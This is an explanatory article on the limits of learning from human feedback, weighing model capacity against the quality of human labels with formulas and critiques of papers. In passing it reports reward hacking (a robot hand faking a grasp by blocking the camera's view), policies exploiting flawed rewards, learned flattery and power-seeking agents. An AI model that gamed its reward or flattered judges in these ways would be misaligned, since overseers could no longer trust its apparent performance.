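# Limits of learning from human feedback: model capacity or the supervision signal

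## How models learn from human feedback and where a shortfall can arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers of language models apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Pretraining supplies knowledge and fluency, but the model also learns to reproduce errors in web text, and the prediction task does not favour helpful answers. Developers therefore collect judgements of the model's answers and train it to produce answers that people rate highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) popularised the modern version with experiments on simulated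 robots and Atari games, and developers applied it to language models within a few years.

Models trained on human feedback still make errors. The model may be unable to do better, or it may be able to, but the human judgements were too unreliable, biased or limited to teach it. These judgements, which can be comparisons, ratings, demonstrations or corrections, make up the supervision signal. The target is what people want the signal to express, such as which answer is correct.

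### From a judge's choice to a trained model

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, the language model GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which the paper counts as false. Suppose a developer wants to train the model to stop making this error. The model produces two candidate answers: A, that nothing in particular happens, and B, that you may develop arthritis. A judge reads both and picks one. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains no reason for the choice and no measure of how much better the chosen answer was.

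Next the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It takes in a question and an answer and puts out one number, the answer's score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as part of the standard procedure:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

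The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, that the judge picks A. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 judges in 100 pick A, the best fit is a gap of 1 in A's favour. If 73 instead pick B because they believe the arthritis story, the best fit is a gap of 1 in B's favour. The reward model has still been fitted correctly, because the votes are the only information it is trained on.

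The formula also assumes that each answer has a single score, which every judge perceives with some random error. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, real preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one number. Preferences can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce a circular preference, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a motive for replacing the single score with a game between preferences.

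In the last step, the answering model (now the policy) generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake this goes wrong. The reward model assigns a score to any string of text, and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, only a tiny fraction of possible strings mean anything to a person, so the policy can drift into nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

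$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. The penalty helps, but a policy's score can still rise while its true quality falls, which is called overoptimisation.

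Rafailov and colleagues write down the exact solution to this problem, and it is worth working through because it shows the model and the labels entering side by side:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose the starting model gives the true answer, A, 20% of the time and another answer, B, 80% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. A reward gap of 1 in A's favour multiplies the odds of A by e², about 7.4, which raises them from 0.25 to 1.85, so the policy now gives A 65% of the time. If the starting model had produced A only once in a million attempts, the same labels would still leave it rarer than one in a hundred thousand. Real training would do even worse, because it learns from answers the policy generates, and the policy would almost never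 generate A for it to be rewarded.

Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this solution so that the policy's own probabilities, relative to the starting model's, replace the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on the recorded choices in one step, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO changes the machinery and leaves the labels as they were. If most judges chose the arthritis answer, DPO learns the arthritis answer too.

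### Where a shortfall can enter

If the policy's answers still include the false claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis after all this training, the error could have arisen at any of five points.

1. The model lacks the knowledge or skill. For the knuckle question this would mean that pretraining never supplied the fact. Long tasks show it more plainly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes a model with 14 billion weights that failed to learn to fix bugs spanning a whole code repository. Its diagnosis is that such a fix needs a long chain of correct steps, mostly beyond what a model of that size can do reliably, and that neither the training code nor the reward was to blame. The argument leans on a further premise, that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it sometimes manages already. Without that premise, more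 training might have done the work of a bigger model.

2. The model has the skill and training does not bring it out. GPT-3 may well have read that the arthritis story is a myth and still repeat the story, because it is the commoner continuation. Getting a model to use what it already has is known as elicitation.

3. The labels are noisy. One judge misreads answer A, another clicks the wrong button. If such slips are independent from judge to judge, averaging over many judges removes them.

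4. The labels are systematically wrong, because the judges share a mistake. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recount a case from robotics in which people watched flat images of a robotic hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself in the line of sight between viewer and object. Every judge with the same view would have made the same mistake, so hiring more of them could not have helped.

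5. The labels are too few, or each carries too little. Casper and colleagues give a neat example of the second problem. Judges always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit, and at 0 in the rest. The second kind is worth 4 on average, yet it loses 60% of the comparisons, and a model that learns only from who won will avoid it. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) turns the general worry into a mathematical bound that a larger dataset alone cannot overcome.

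Systematic errors in human feedback can make a very capable model look weak. *Deep Learning for Physicists* points out that judges may mark down a correct answer because they cannot follow it. The model then learns not to give such answers, and an observer cannot distinguish it from a model that was never able to produce them.

### What "model capacity" runs together

Explanations that attribute a shortfall to the model usually refer to its capacity, meaning what it can represent and do. Capacity includes architecture (the layout of the computation), size (the number of adjustable weights) and pretraining (what text the model was first trained on, and how much), and an experiment can vary each separately. Two models of the same architecture and size can differ completely on the knuckle question if one was pretrained on medical reviews and the other on folklore.

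The number of trainable weights is set by the training run and can be much smaller than the model. A developer can freeze a large model and train only a small added set of weights (an adapter), which leaves little capacity for change. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) treats this capacity as a separate quantity and argues that reinforcement learning needs less of it than imitation of worked examples does. When someone reports that a model "lacked capacity" after adapter training, it can be unclear whether they mean the model or the adapter.

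An early result shows that a smaller model can be more useful than a much larger one. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations and then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used this data to train the InstructGPT models, which share GPT-3's architecture. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. A shortage of weights was therefore not the main reason the original answers were unsatisfying. But because the models were judged by human preference, errors that the judges could not see would not have counted against either model.

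### A test for telling the causes apart

A shortfall is due to the supervision signal if better labels would remove it even if the model stayed the same, and due to the model if a better model would remove it even if the labels stayed the same.

Lin and colleagues had reasoned in a similar way about pretraining. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct figure is 152,643), which they attributed to the model not having learned its training text well enough. They suspected that the answer about knuckles had the opposite cause, and that the model had learned the misconceptions in its text too well. If so, larger models should make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. On their questions the largest models were generally the least truthful, and in one family the largest was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. They added that odd phrasing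 in their questions might trip larger models for unrelated reasons, and ran further experiments to check. These models date from 2021 and had no feedback training, so little can be inferred from the finding about current systems. Their method of changing one factor and watching whether errors become more or less common has lasted. The finding is also a reason for caution about the second counterfactual, since a bigger model is not necessarily a better one.

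Better labels and a better starting model can each fix the same shortfall. The policy in the earlier example gives the true answer about knuckles 65% of the time. If the labels improve until 88 judges in 100 choose that answer, and the starting model stays the same, the formula gives 93%. If the labels stay the same but the starting model already gives the true answer half the time, the result is 88%. Either change removes most of the error, so there is no point arguing over which was the real cause. In other cases, neither change does much alone, but the two together do a great deal.

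The test does not account for the training procedure. A model that has the skill and is trained on sound labels can still make errors if the run is poorly tuned, and a better procedure would remove those errors without changing the model or the labels. A fair comparison has to hold the procedure fixed or tune it equally well on both sides, which is easy to neglect.

Whether the limit is model capacity or the supervision signal determines where money should be spent. Simple labels can be very cheap. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 5,000 of them took about five hours of work, which would cost roughly $36 at the American minimum wage. Expert review of long answers costs far more, and a larger model means paying for pretraining again. More judges can reduce noise in the labels, but correcting a misconception they share requires different judges or a verifier, a check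 that bypasses human judgement, such as running a program to see whether it works. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the misconception in the reward model. If the model lacks the skill, expert labels will only identify its failures more precisely.

### How Casper and colleagues sorted the problems in 2023

In the best-known attempt to map these failures, Casper and colleagues (2023) surveyed the literature and classified each problem by the step where it arises. They also labeled each one tractable or fundamental, calling a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF.

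| Where the problem arises | Fundamental | Tractable |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People judge hard tasks poorly; people can be misled; quality trades off against cost; richer feedback takes more effort | Unrepresentative judges; judges with harmful biases; deliberate sabotage; careless mistakes; judges who see only part of the situation; skewed data collection |
| Reward model | A reward function captures one person's values poorly; a single function cannot represent a diverse society; correct labels can still yield a poor reward model; policies exploit an imperfect reward | Evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive |
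| Policy | Failure in deployment despite correct rewards; optimal agents tend to seek power | Unstable training; vulnerability to hostile inputs; biases from pretraining; loss of variety in answers |
| Reward model and policy together | None | Each shifts the data the other depends on; efficiency pulls against overfitting |

Casper and colleagues classify problems as tractable or fundamental by whether a fix would still count as RLHF, not by whether better labels would remove the error. So although eight of the ten fundamental problems concern the feedback or the reward model, the table does not show that the signal is at fault. Careless mistakes are errors in the labels, yet they count as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them. A reward model that learns the wrong thing from correct labels counts as fundamental. They themselves call the distinction soft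 and describe several of their placements as marginal.

The survey's strongest argument for a limit in the supervision signal is that people cannot judge hard tasks well. It cites an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. It also cites three studies in which judges agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret, because some of the disagreement is noise and some comes from people who want different things. The usual training treats all of it as noise, so the model learns the majority's preferences. The survey collects these findings but does not measure how much of a given model's error each problem causes.

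Later overviews identify many of the same problems. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still lists the scalability and quality of feedback and the difficulty of reward modelling as the main research bottlenecks. It adds that feedback from AI judges, a cheaper substitute for human ones, can inherit or amplify the judging model's biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, has separate sections on overoptimisation and disagreement among annotators. Practice has changed more than these overviews have, because developers now also train against verifiers for mathematics and much of programming. The first row of the table therefore applies most to work that nobody can check mechanically.

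## The case that the human signal sets the limit

The strongest reason to think that the human signal sets the limit is that a learner cannot recover information that the labels do not contain. If every judge believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, their labels will favour that answer whether or not it is true, so neither a person nor a larger model could tell from those labels whether it is.

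Information theory gives the argument an exact form. Mutual information, written $I(X;Z)$, measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$ on average. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let $U$ be the target, $Y$ the labels and $\theta$ the trained model. If the target can influence the model only by way of the labels, then

$$I(U;\theta)\;\le\;I(U;Y)$$

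Under the data-processing inequality, no way of processing the labels yields more information about the target than the labels contain. This limit does not depend on the number of weights, the computing power or the training method.

The argument assumes that the labels are the model's only source of information about $U$. Software can turn a blurred photograph of a number plate into crisp digits, but if the blur destroyed the original digits, the new ones are guesses based on other plates in its training data. Language models also have other data to draw on. If $W$ is the pretraining text, the inequality should be $I(U;\theta)\le I(U;Y,W)$, and for the knuckle question $W$ probably contains the medical evidence that the judges never read. The argument is therefore strongest when neither the judges nor the pretraining text can supply the answer, as with a scientific idea that nobody has tried.

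### Judging before the consequences are known

Silver and Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, make the best-known recent claim of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to human prejudgement, their term for having an expert rate an agent's action before anyone has seen what it leads to. Relying on this, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

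They propose rewarding the agent for what happens in the world. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate, a tutor from exam results and a materials scientist from measurements of strength. They call these grounded rewards, and a person can supply one. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging the cake, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports that it was good is supplying a grounded reward. The eater may be a worse cook than the expert, but has learned something from the cake that was not in the recipe. They therefore object to people judging before the outcome is known, and replacing those people with AI judges who also only read the recipe would not meet the objection.

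Silver and Sutton imagine an agent trained on expert answers a thousand years ago. It might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and an agent trained three hundred years ago might have explained them in Newtonian terms. People moved past each way of thinking by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect an agent that can't test ideas against the world to become an echo chamber of existing knowledge.

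Their examples of success come from domains with exact checks. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaZero found strategies in chess and Go that were new to human players. These cases show how much an outside check can add, but they do not measure the ceiling on learning from human judgment. That would require a second AlphaProof trained on mathematicians' opinions of its proofs, and the paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. "Impenetrable" is also too strong if it means that an agent can never outdo its judges. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on human demonstrations and preferences, without the games' own scores, and it was superhuman at two of nine Atari games.

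Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user might ask to get fitter, and that a neural network would turn this goal into a reward built from heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's reported satisfaction would then correct the network over time, so a small amount of human data could steer a large amount of autonomous learning. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* treats this passage as their plan for keeping such agents aligned with what people want, and argues that the problem remains unsolved. For example, a drug that slows the heart would improve one of the measurements without making the user fitter, and the only protection in this scheme is that the user might notice. Grounded rewards give the agent more information about the world, but information about what people want still has to come from people.

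### How much one label can carry

*The Alignment Bottleneck*, the 2025 preprint behind the bound mentioned earlier, models that route as a channel with two stages. A person forms a judgement about the target, then records the judgement as a label. The channel capacity of this whole path, called the supervision channel, is the largest number of bits about the target that one label can carry. By the data-processing inequality, it cannot exceed the capacity of either stage.

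Take a question with two equally likely answers. A judge reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time and, through haste or a confusing form, records the conclusion correctly 88% of the time. The label is right if both steps succeed or both fail, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73%. A label that is right with probability $p$ carries

$$1-H(p)\ \text{bits},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

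The judgement alone would carry 0.28 bits and the recording step could pass on 0.47, but the finished label carries only about 0.16. A perfect recording form would raise this only to 0.28, because the rest of the loss occurs in the judgement itself. Information also falls faster than accuracy. A judge who is right 90% of the time supplies about 0.53 bits per label, while one who is right 63% of the time supplies 0.05, roughly a tenth as much.

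The preprint turns channel capacity into a bound on error with Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information. Suppose there are $M$ possible targets, all equally likely, and the learner must identify the right one. Fano's inequality puts the probability of a wrong guess at no less than $1-(I+\log 2)/\log M$, where $I$ is the information the learner has received. A right guess may still leave some loss, up to $\varepsilon$, and a wrong guess costs at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. Since $I$ cannot exceed the channel capacity $C$, the expected loss, or risk, satisfies

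$$R\;\ge\;(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+\log 2}{\log M}\right)$$

If the bracket is negative, the bound is simply zero.

Let there be 1,024 possible targets, with no loss for a right guess and a loss of 1 for a wrong one ($\varepsilon=0$, $\Delta=1$). Picking out one target from 1,024 takes 10 bits. In bits, $\log 2$ is 1, so a single label that is right 73% of the time gives

$$R\;\ge\;1-\frac{0.16+1}{10}\;\approx\;0.88$$

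By Fano's inequality, the learner will be wrong at least 88% of the time. This minimum can be far below the true error rate, which here would be more than 99%, because even a faultless yes or no leaves 512 candidates.

The same formula can be solved for the channel capacity needed to reach a chosen level of risk. To reduce the error in this example to 5%, each label would have to carry at least 8.5 bits, but a choice between two answers carries at most one. A rating scale would need over 350 levels, more than any judge can use reliably, so in practice the judge would have to write something. Doubling the number of possible targets adds almost one bit to the requirement. According to the preprint, a system meant to serve many people with different values therefore needs a proportionally better channel.

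The algebra is standard, and a reader can verify it by hand, but nobody can read the inputs $M$ or $C$ directly off a real labelling project. The preprint leaves measuring channel capacity to future work. It also requires checking, for every new task, that the penalty for choosing the wrong target is as large as the formula assumes.

### Whether more labels help

*The Alignment Bottleneck* also draws a bolder conclusion, that adding labels alone cannot cross the bound if the channel capacity and the complexity of the target are fixed. The formula indeed does not include the number of labels. Whether this matters to a developer depends on what the labels are about.

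In the preprint's model, each case has its own target, drawn independently of the others, and the learner has to infer it from the label for that case. An example is a translation service in which each customer wants one of 1,024 styles, regardless of what other customers want, and gives one click of feedback. Even with a million customers, the service has only one click about each, so it learns at most 0.16 bits about what that customer wants, and the bound of 0.88 holds for every customer.

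Now suppose that all the customers want the same style. Each click adds to what the earlier ones revealed. If their errors are independent, $n$ clicks can carry up to $0.16n$ bits between them, and the bound becomes

$$R\;\ge\;1-\frac{0.16\,n+1}{10}$$

With the unrounded figure of 0.1585 bits per label, this reaches zero at 57 labels. At that point the argument no longer rules out success, though it doesn't show that 57 labels are enough. A crude method can succeed with 500. It numbers the styles from 0 to 1,023 in binary and asks fifty judges a yes-or-no question about each of the ten digits. The majority answers identify the style with a probability above 95%. The second half of the preprint is more consistent with this than its conclusion is, because there the information that the labels can carry about all the cases together grows in proportion to the number of labels.

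RLHF resembles the shared style more than the separate ones. Developers collect labels on thousands of questions because they expect the answers to follow general rules, such as that answers should be true, and they want the model to apply those rules to questions nobody has labelled. More labels can therefore help with label noise (slips that vary from judge to judge) in most cases of interest. They cannot help with matters that differ from case to case and follow no general rule, such as what a particular user meant by an ambiguous request.

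The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and here the pessimists have a better point. If the 27% of wrong clicks all come from one shared misunderstanding, the thousandth label adds almost nothing to the first few hundred. The preprint describes what might happen if training continues anyway. It divides what a model learns from the labels into information about the target and a remainder. Once the model has learned all the information about the target, it can improve its fit only by learning the remainder, which includes the judges' habits, such as any taste for flattery. This is a plausible account of why models trained on feedback flatter people, but the preprint offers it as an interpretation and does not test it.

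### When two targets produce the same labels

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, aims to prove that human supervision leaves an error floor, meaning an error that more data or a larger model cannot remove while the kind of label stays the same. The theorem covers any learner that gets most of its information about the target from people. If human labels omit anything relevant to the target, such a learner's error stays above its best possible value by a positive amount. Rodriguez Dominguez divides this excess error into parts caused by annotation noise, distorted preferences and the compression of meaning into words.

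The premises already contain most of the conclusion. Assumption 3 of the paper is that the predictor that best fits human labels, $f_H$, differs by a positive gap from the predictor that is best by the true target, $f^*$. A learner trained on human labels tends towards $f_H$, so it ends up at least that far from $f^*$. Someone who doubts that human labels impose a floor on, say, programming tasks doubts that the gap is positive there, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. Rodriguez Dominguez derives the result in six mathematical frameworks, from operator theory to category theory, but by the paper's own account the floor is positive in all six for the same reason, so the extra derivations don't make the premise more likely to be true.

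Ordinary noise also probably isn't part of a permanent error floor, because independent mistakes average out. Noise makes the best-fitting predictor choose the wrong answer only if it is lopsided enough to change which answer gets the majority of labels, and noise that lopsided is a systematic error.

A second argument in the paper, in Assumption 4 and Theorem 5, is much stronger. It concerns non-identifiability, where two different targets would produce exactly the same labels. For example, the knuckle judges choose the arthritis answer equally often in a world where cracking your knuckles is harmless and in one where it causes arthritis. Because the data have the same statistics in both worlds, any training method will produce the same models with the same probabilities. If training towards the wrong target adds a loss of $g$, and the two worlds are equally likely, the expected loss is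 at least $g/2$. This bound holds for any number of labels and a model of any size, and only information from outside those labels can distinguish the two worlds.

This can happen even when judges make no mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes an agent choosing between a safe option and a gamble, where the gamble is the better choice if its prize is worth more than 10. This would be true, for example, if the gamble gave an even chance of winning the prize or losing 10, and the safe option paid zero. Judges who prefer the attempt with the better outcome will always rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is worth 9 or 11. A reward model can therefore match an infinite number of correct labels and still lead the agent to choose wrongly.

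The labels here are correct, but they only rank outcomes, and the agent needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. The paper considers a different kind of judge, who asks whether the decision was good given what the agent could have known. This judge would favour the gamble at a prize of 11 even when it lost, so the two prizes would no longer produce the same labels. The instructions to judges can therefore change what the labels can convey. However, the paper finds the same weakness in a simpler rule that also judges decisions but relies on how events turned out.

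*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) generalises the point about strength of preference. It shows that for any starting model and any method of learning from noiseless preferences, there is some objective on which the trained model falls short of the best achievable one by at least a multiplicative factor. Voting theory calls this shortfall distortion. Elections lose information in the same way when ballots record the order of candidates but not how much each voter cares. The result rules out a better preference-learning algorithm as a general fix, though it doesn't show that the shortfall affects the objectives people actually care about.

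Noise in human judgments can make them more informative. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges disagree less as the gap between two answers' scores widens, so the rate of disagreement reveals the size of the gap. If judges never erred, they would always choose the better answer, and their choices wouldn't show how much better it was. According to *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consistent noise of this kind can supply enough information to find the best policy, but only if the developer knows in advance how noise relates to strength of preference. The paper adds that under some natural noise models, including some that satisfy the Bradley-Terry formula, the data are still insufficient.

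Even where the fix works in principle, it may require a great many labels. If judges followed the Bradley-Terry formula in the gambling example, they would prefer the safe outcome to the prize about once in 8,100 comparisons for a prize of 9, and once in 60,000 for a prize of 11. Telling the two prizes apart would take tens of thousands of labels on one easy question.

When two targets produce identical labels, collecting more labels doesn't help tell them apart. A plain shortage of data is different because more labels do help, though slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives limits that depend on the number of comparisons, $M$, and uses a construction that compares every pair in a set of answers once. With $M$ comparisons, that set can have only about $\sqrt{2M}$ members, so 5,000 comparisons cover about 100 answers, and doubling the number of answers takes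 about four times as many comparisons.

### When judges are unreliable on a hidden subset of cases

Real judges are usually reliable on most cases and unreliable on a few, and nobody knows which few. This problem lies between label noise and non-identifiability, and the mathematics shows how one gradually becomes the other.

Suppose two targets are possible, and they call for different behaviour only on a hidden fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Elsewhere the labels look the same under both. On the hidden cases the labels lean slightly, so that a given answer wins with probability $\tfrac12+b$ under one target and $\tfrac12-b$ under the other. Mistaking one target for the other costs $g$. If cases arrive at random and the learner has asked for $n$ labels, a standard argument about telling two hypotheses apart gives

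$$\text{expected loss}\;\ge\;\frac{g}{4}\,e^{-n\alpha\kappa},\qquad \kappa=4b\,\operatorname{artanh}(2b)\approx 8b^2$$

The minimum loss shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, but this does not mean a learner needs exponentially many labels. The number of labels the bound requires grows only in proportion to $1/(\alpha b^2)$.

If judges lean 60 to 40 on a hidden 1% of cases, $b$ is 0.1. The formula then requires at least 40 labels on the hidden cases to keep the expected loss below 1% of $g$. That means about 4,000 labels overall, because only one label in a hundred falls on a hidden case. A learner that pools all the cases would need far more, up to 2.3 million, because the slight lean in the hidden cases has to be detected against the random variation in all the others.

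A calibration oracle is any device that marks the cases where feedback is unreliable, without giving the right answers. It makes most of this labeling unnecessary. If the marks are perfect, the developer can scan incoming cases and collect labels only for the marked ones. About 230 labels are then sure to be enough, and the developer has to scan about 23,000 cases to find the ones to label. If the oracle marks only half of the unreliable cases, the developer has to scan twice as many.

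The oracle doesn't help with the knuckle judges, however. If they lean the same way whichever target is correct, $b$ is zero, $\kappa$ is zero, and the expected loss never falls below $g/4$, no matter how many labels they give. Marking the case as unreliable then helps only if someone sends it to a different judge or a verifier. Shared errors are also a problem for building the oracle. One proposal is to train two reward models on separate data and mark the cases where they disagree. This should find areas of confusion, but it will miss a misconception that the judges share, because both models will have learned it.

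### What the experiments behind the error floor measured

Whether real feedback has an error floor is an empirical question, and Rodriguez Dominguez reports experiments meant to show that it does. The paper appeared in the proceedings of an IEEE conference in May 2026, so it has had more vetting than *The Alignment Bottleneck*, which is a preprint. But the results are strange enough to need independent replication, which conference acceptance does not provide.

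The main experiment trained three small reward models on a public set of human preference labels, then compared two ways of choosing the better answer from a pair. The human-only method used the reward model's score. The hybrid method gave equal weight to that score and to the probability that TinyLlama, a small language model, assigned to each answer. The table shows the share of held-out pairs on which each method agreed with the human label, for increasing numbers of training pairs.

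| Reward model | Method | 2,000 pairs | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | Human-only | 0.373 | 0.410 | 0.429 | 0.437 |
| BERT-tiny | Hybrid | 0.411 | 0.409 | 0.427 | 0.461 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Human-only | 0.355 | 0.406 | 0.446 | 0.441 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Hybrid | 0.395 | 0.409 | 0.430 | 0.447 |
| RoBERTa-base | Human-only | 0.349 | 0.397 | 0.444 | 0.457 |
| RoBERTa-base | Hybrid | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.428 | 0.465 |

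Every score in the table is below 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The human-only scores run from 0.35 to 0.46. RoBERTa-base scored 0.35 after training on 2,000 pairs, so reversing its choices would have been right 65% of the time. With 300 test pairs, the paper's default, luck typically moves a score by about 0.03, so it cannot explain a result that far below chance. A fault in the setup, such as labels reversed between training and testing, is a likelier explanation than a limit on human supervision. In another test, randomly flipping 40% of the training labels lowered BERT-tiny's score only from 0.399 to 0.389, which means the model was not learning much from the original labels.

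Even at face value, the table does not show a floor. A floor would appear as accuracy leveling off while data keeps growing, but accuracy mostly rises, with one small dip for DistilRoBERTa at the end. At 8,000 pairs, the human-only method scores higher than the hybrid for all three models, which contradicts the paper's claim that the hybrid matches or exceeds it at every size. A deeper problem is that these scores measure agreement with held-out human labels, so they cannot reveal a gap between human labels and some truer target, however wide it is.

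Two further experiments had a known target. In an artificial task with a reward function specified in advance, the scores drifted further from the true reward as the human component gained weight, but the accuracy of the resulting choices stayed between 0.49 and 0.51. The other experiment used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Each pair consisted of one correct and one incorrect solution, and the human-only method chose the correct one 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.8% when an auxiliary signal made up a quarter of the total weight, 98.3% at half, and 100% at three quarters. But the auxiliary signal checked the solution's final answer against the answer key, so adding it would improve accuracy whether or not human supervision has a floor.

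A test on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has a similar weakness. It used a reward model for style in place of human judgement, and that model chose the working program 48.1% of the time. A signal based on whether the program passed its tests scored 100%. A hybrid of the two signals also scored 48.1%, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to the way the experiment rescaled them before combining them. It is plausible that a style model cannot tell which program works, but this is little evidence about how well people can tell when they read or run the code.

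The 69.6% on GSM8K is the closest thing in the paper to a measurement of how far human-style supervision falls short on a task with known answers. It comes from a single setting, with one reward model size and one number of labels, so a weak reward model could explain it as easily as a weak supervision signal.

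## The case that the model sets the limit

The clearest evidence that the model sets the limit comes from training without human judges. In mathematics and programming, a verifier can mark each answer right or wrong, which removes most of the noise and shared misconceptions in human labels. When a model trained this way still fails, human error is not the cause, although right-or-wrong marks may provide too little information.

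People who think the model sets the limit make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that feedback mainly selects among behaviors the pretrained model already has, so no label can select a behavior it lacks. The second is that a well-pretrained model needs very little feedback. The third is that the architecture or the training procedure stops models from learning what people try to teach them.

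### Feedback as selection

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each question several times, a verifier marks the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The commonest version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. If every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model that solves a question once in a thousand tries will fail every attempt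 in a group of eight more than 99% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of training adds anything to the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Given $n$ attempts at a problem, $c$ of them correct, the estimate is

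$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems at any attempt. Its pass@1 is 1%, but its pass@256 is 92%. Another model always solves the same 50 problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 50% on both measures.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models generally overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The table shows results for a 7-billion-weight model over the course of GRPO training on a set of hard mathematics problems.

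| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on held-out problems nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five points. Most of the benefit came early, and the last 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones.

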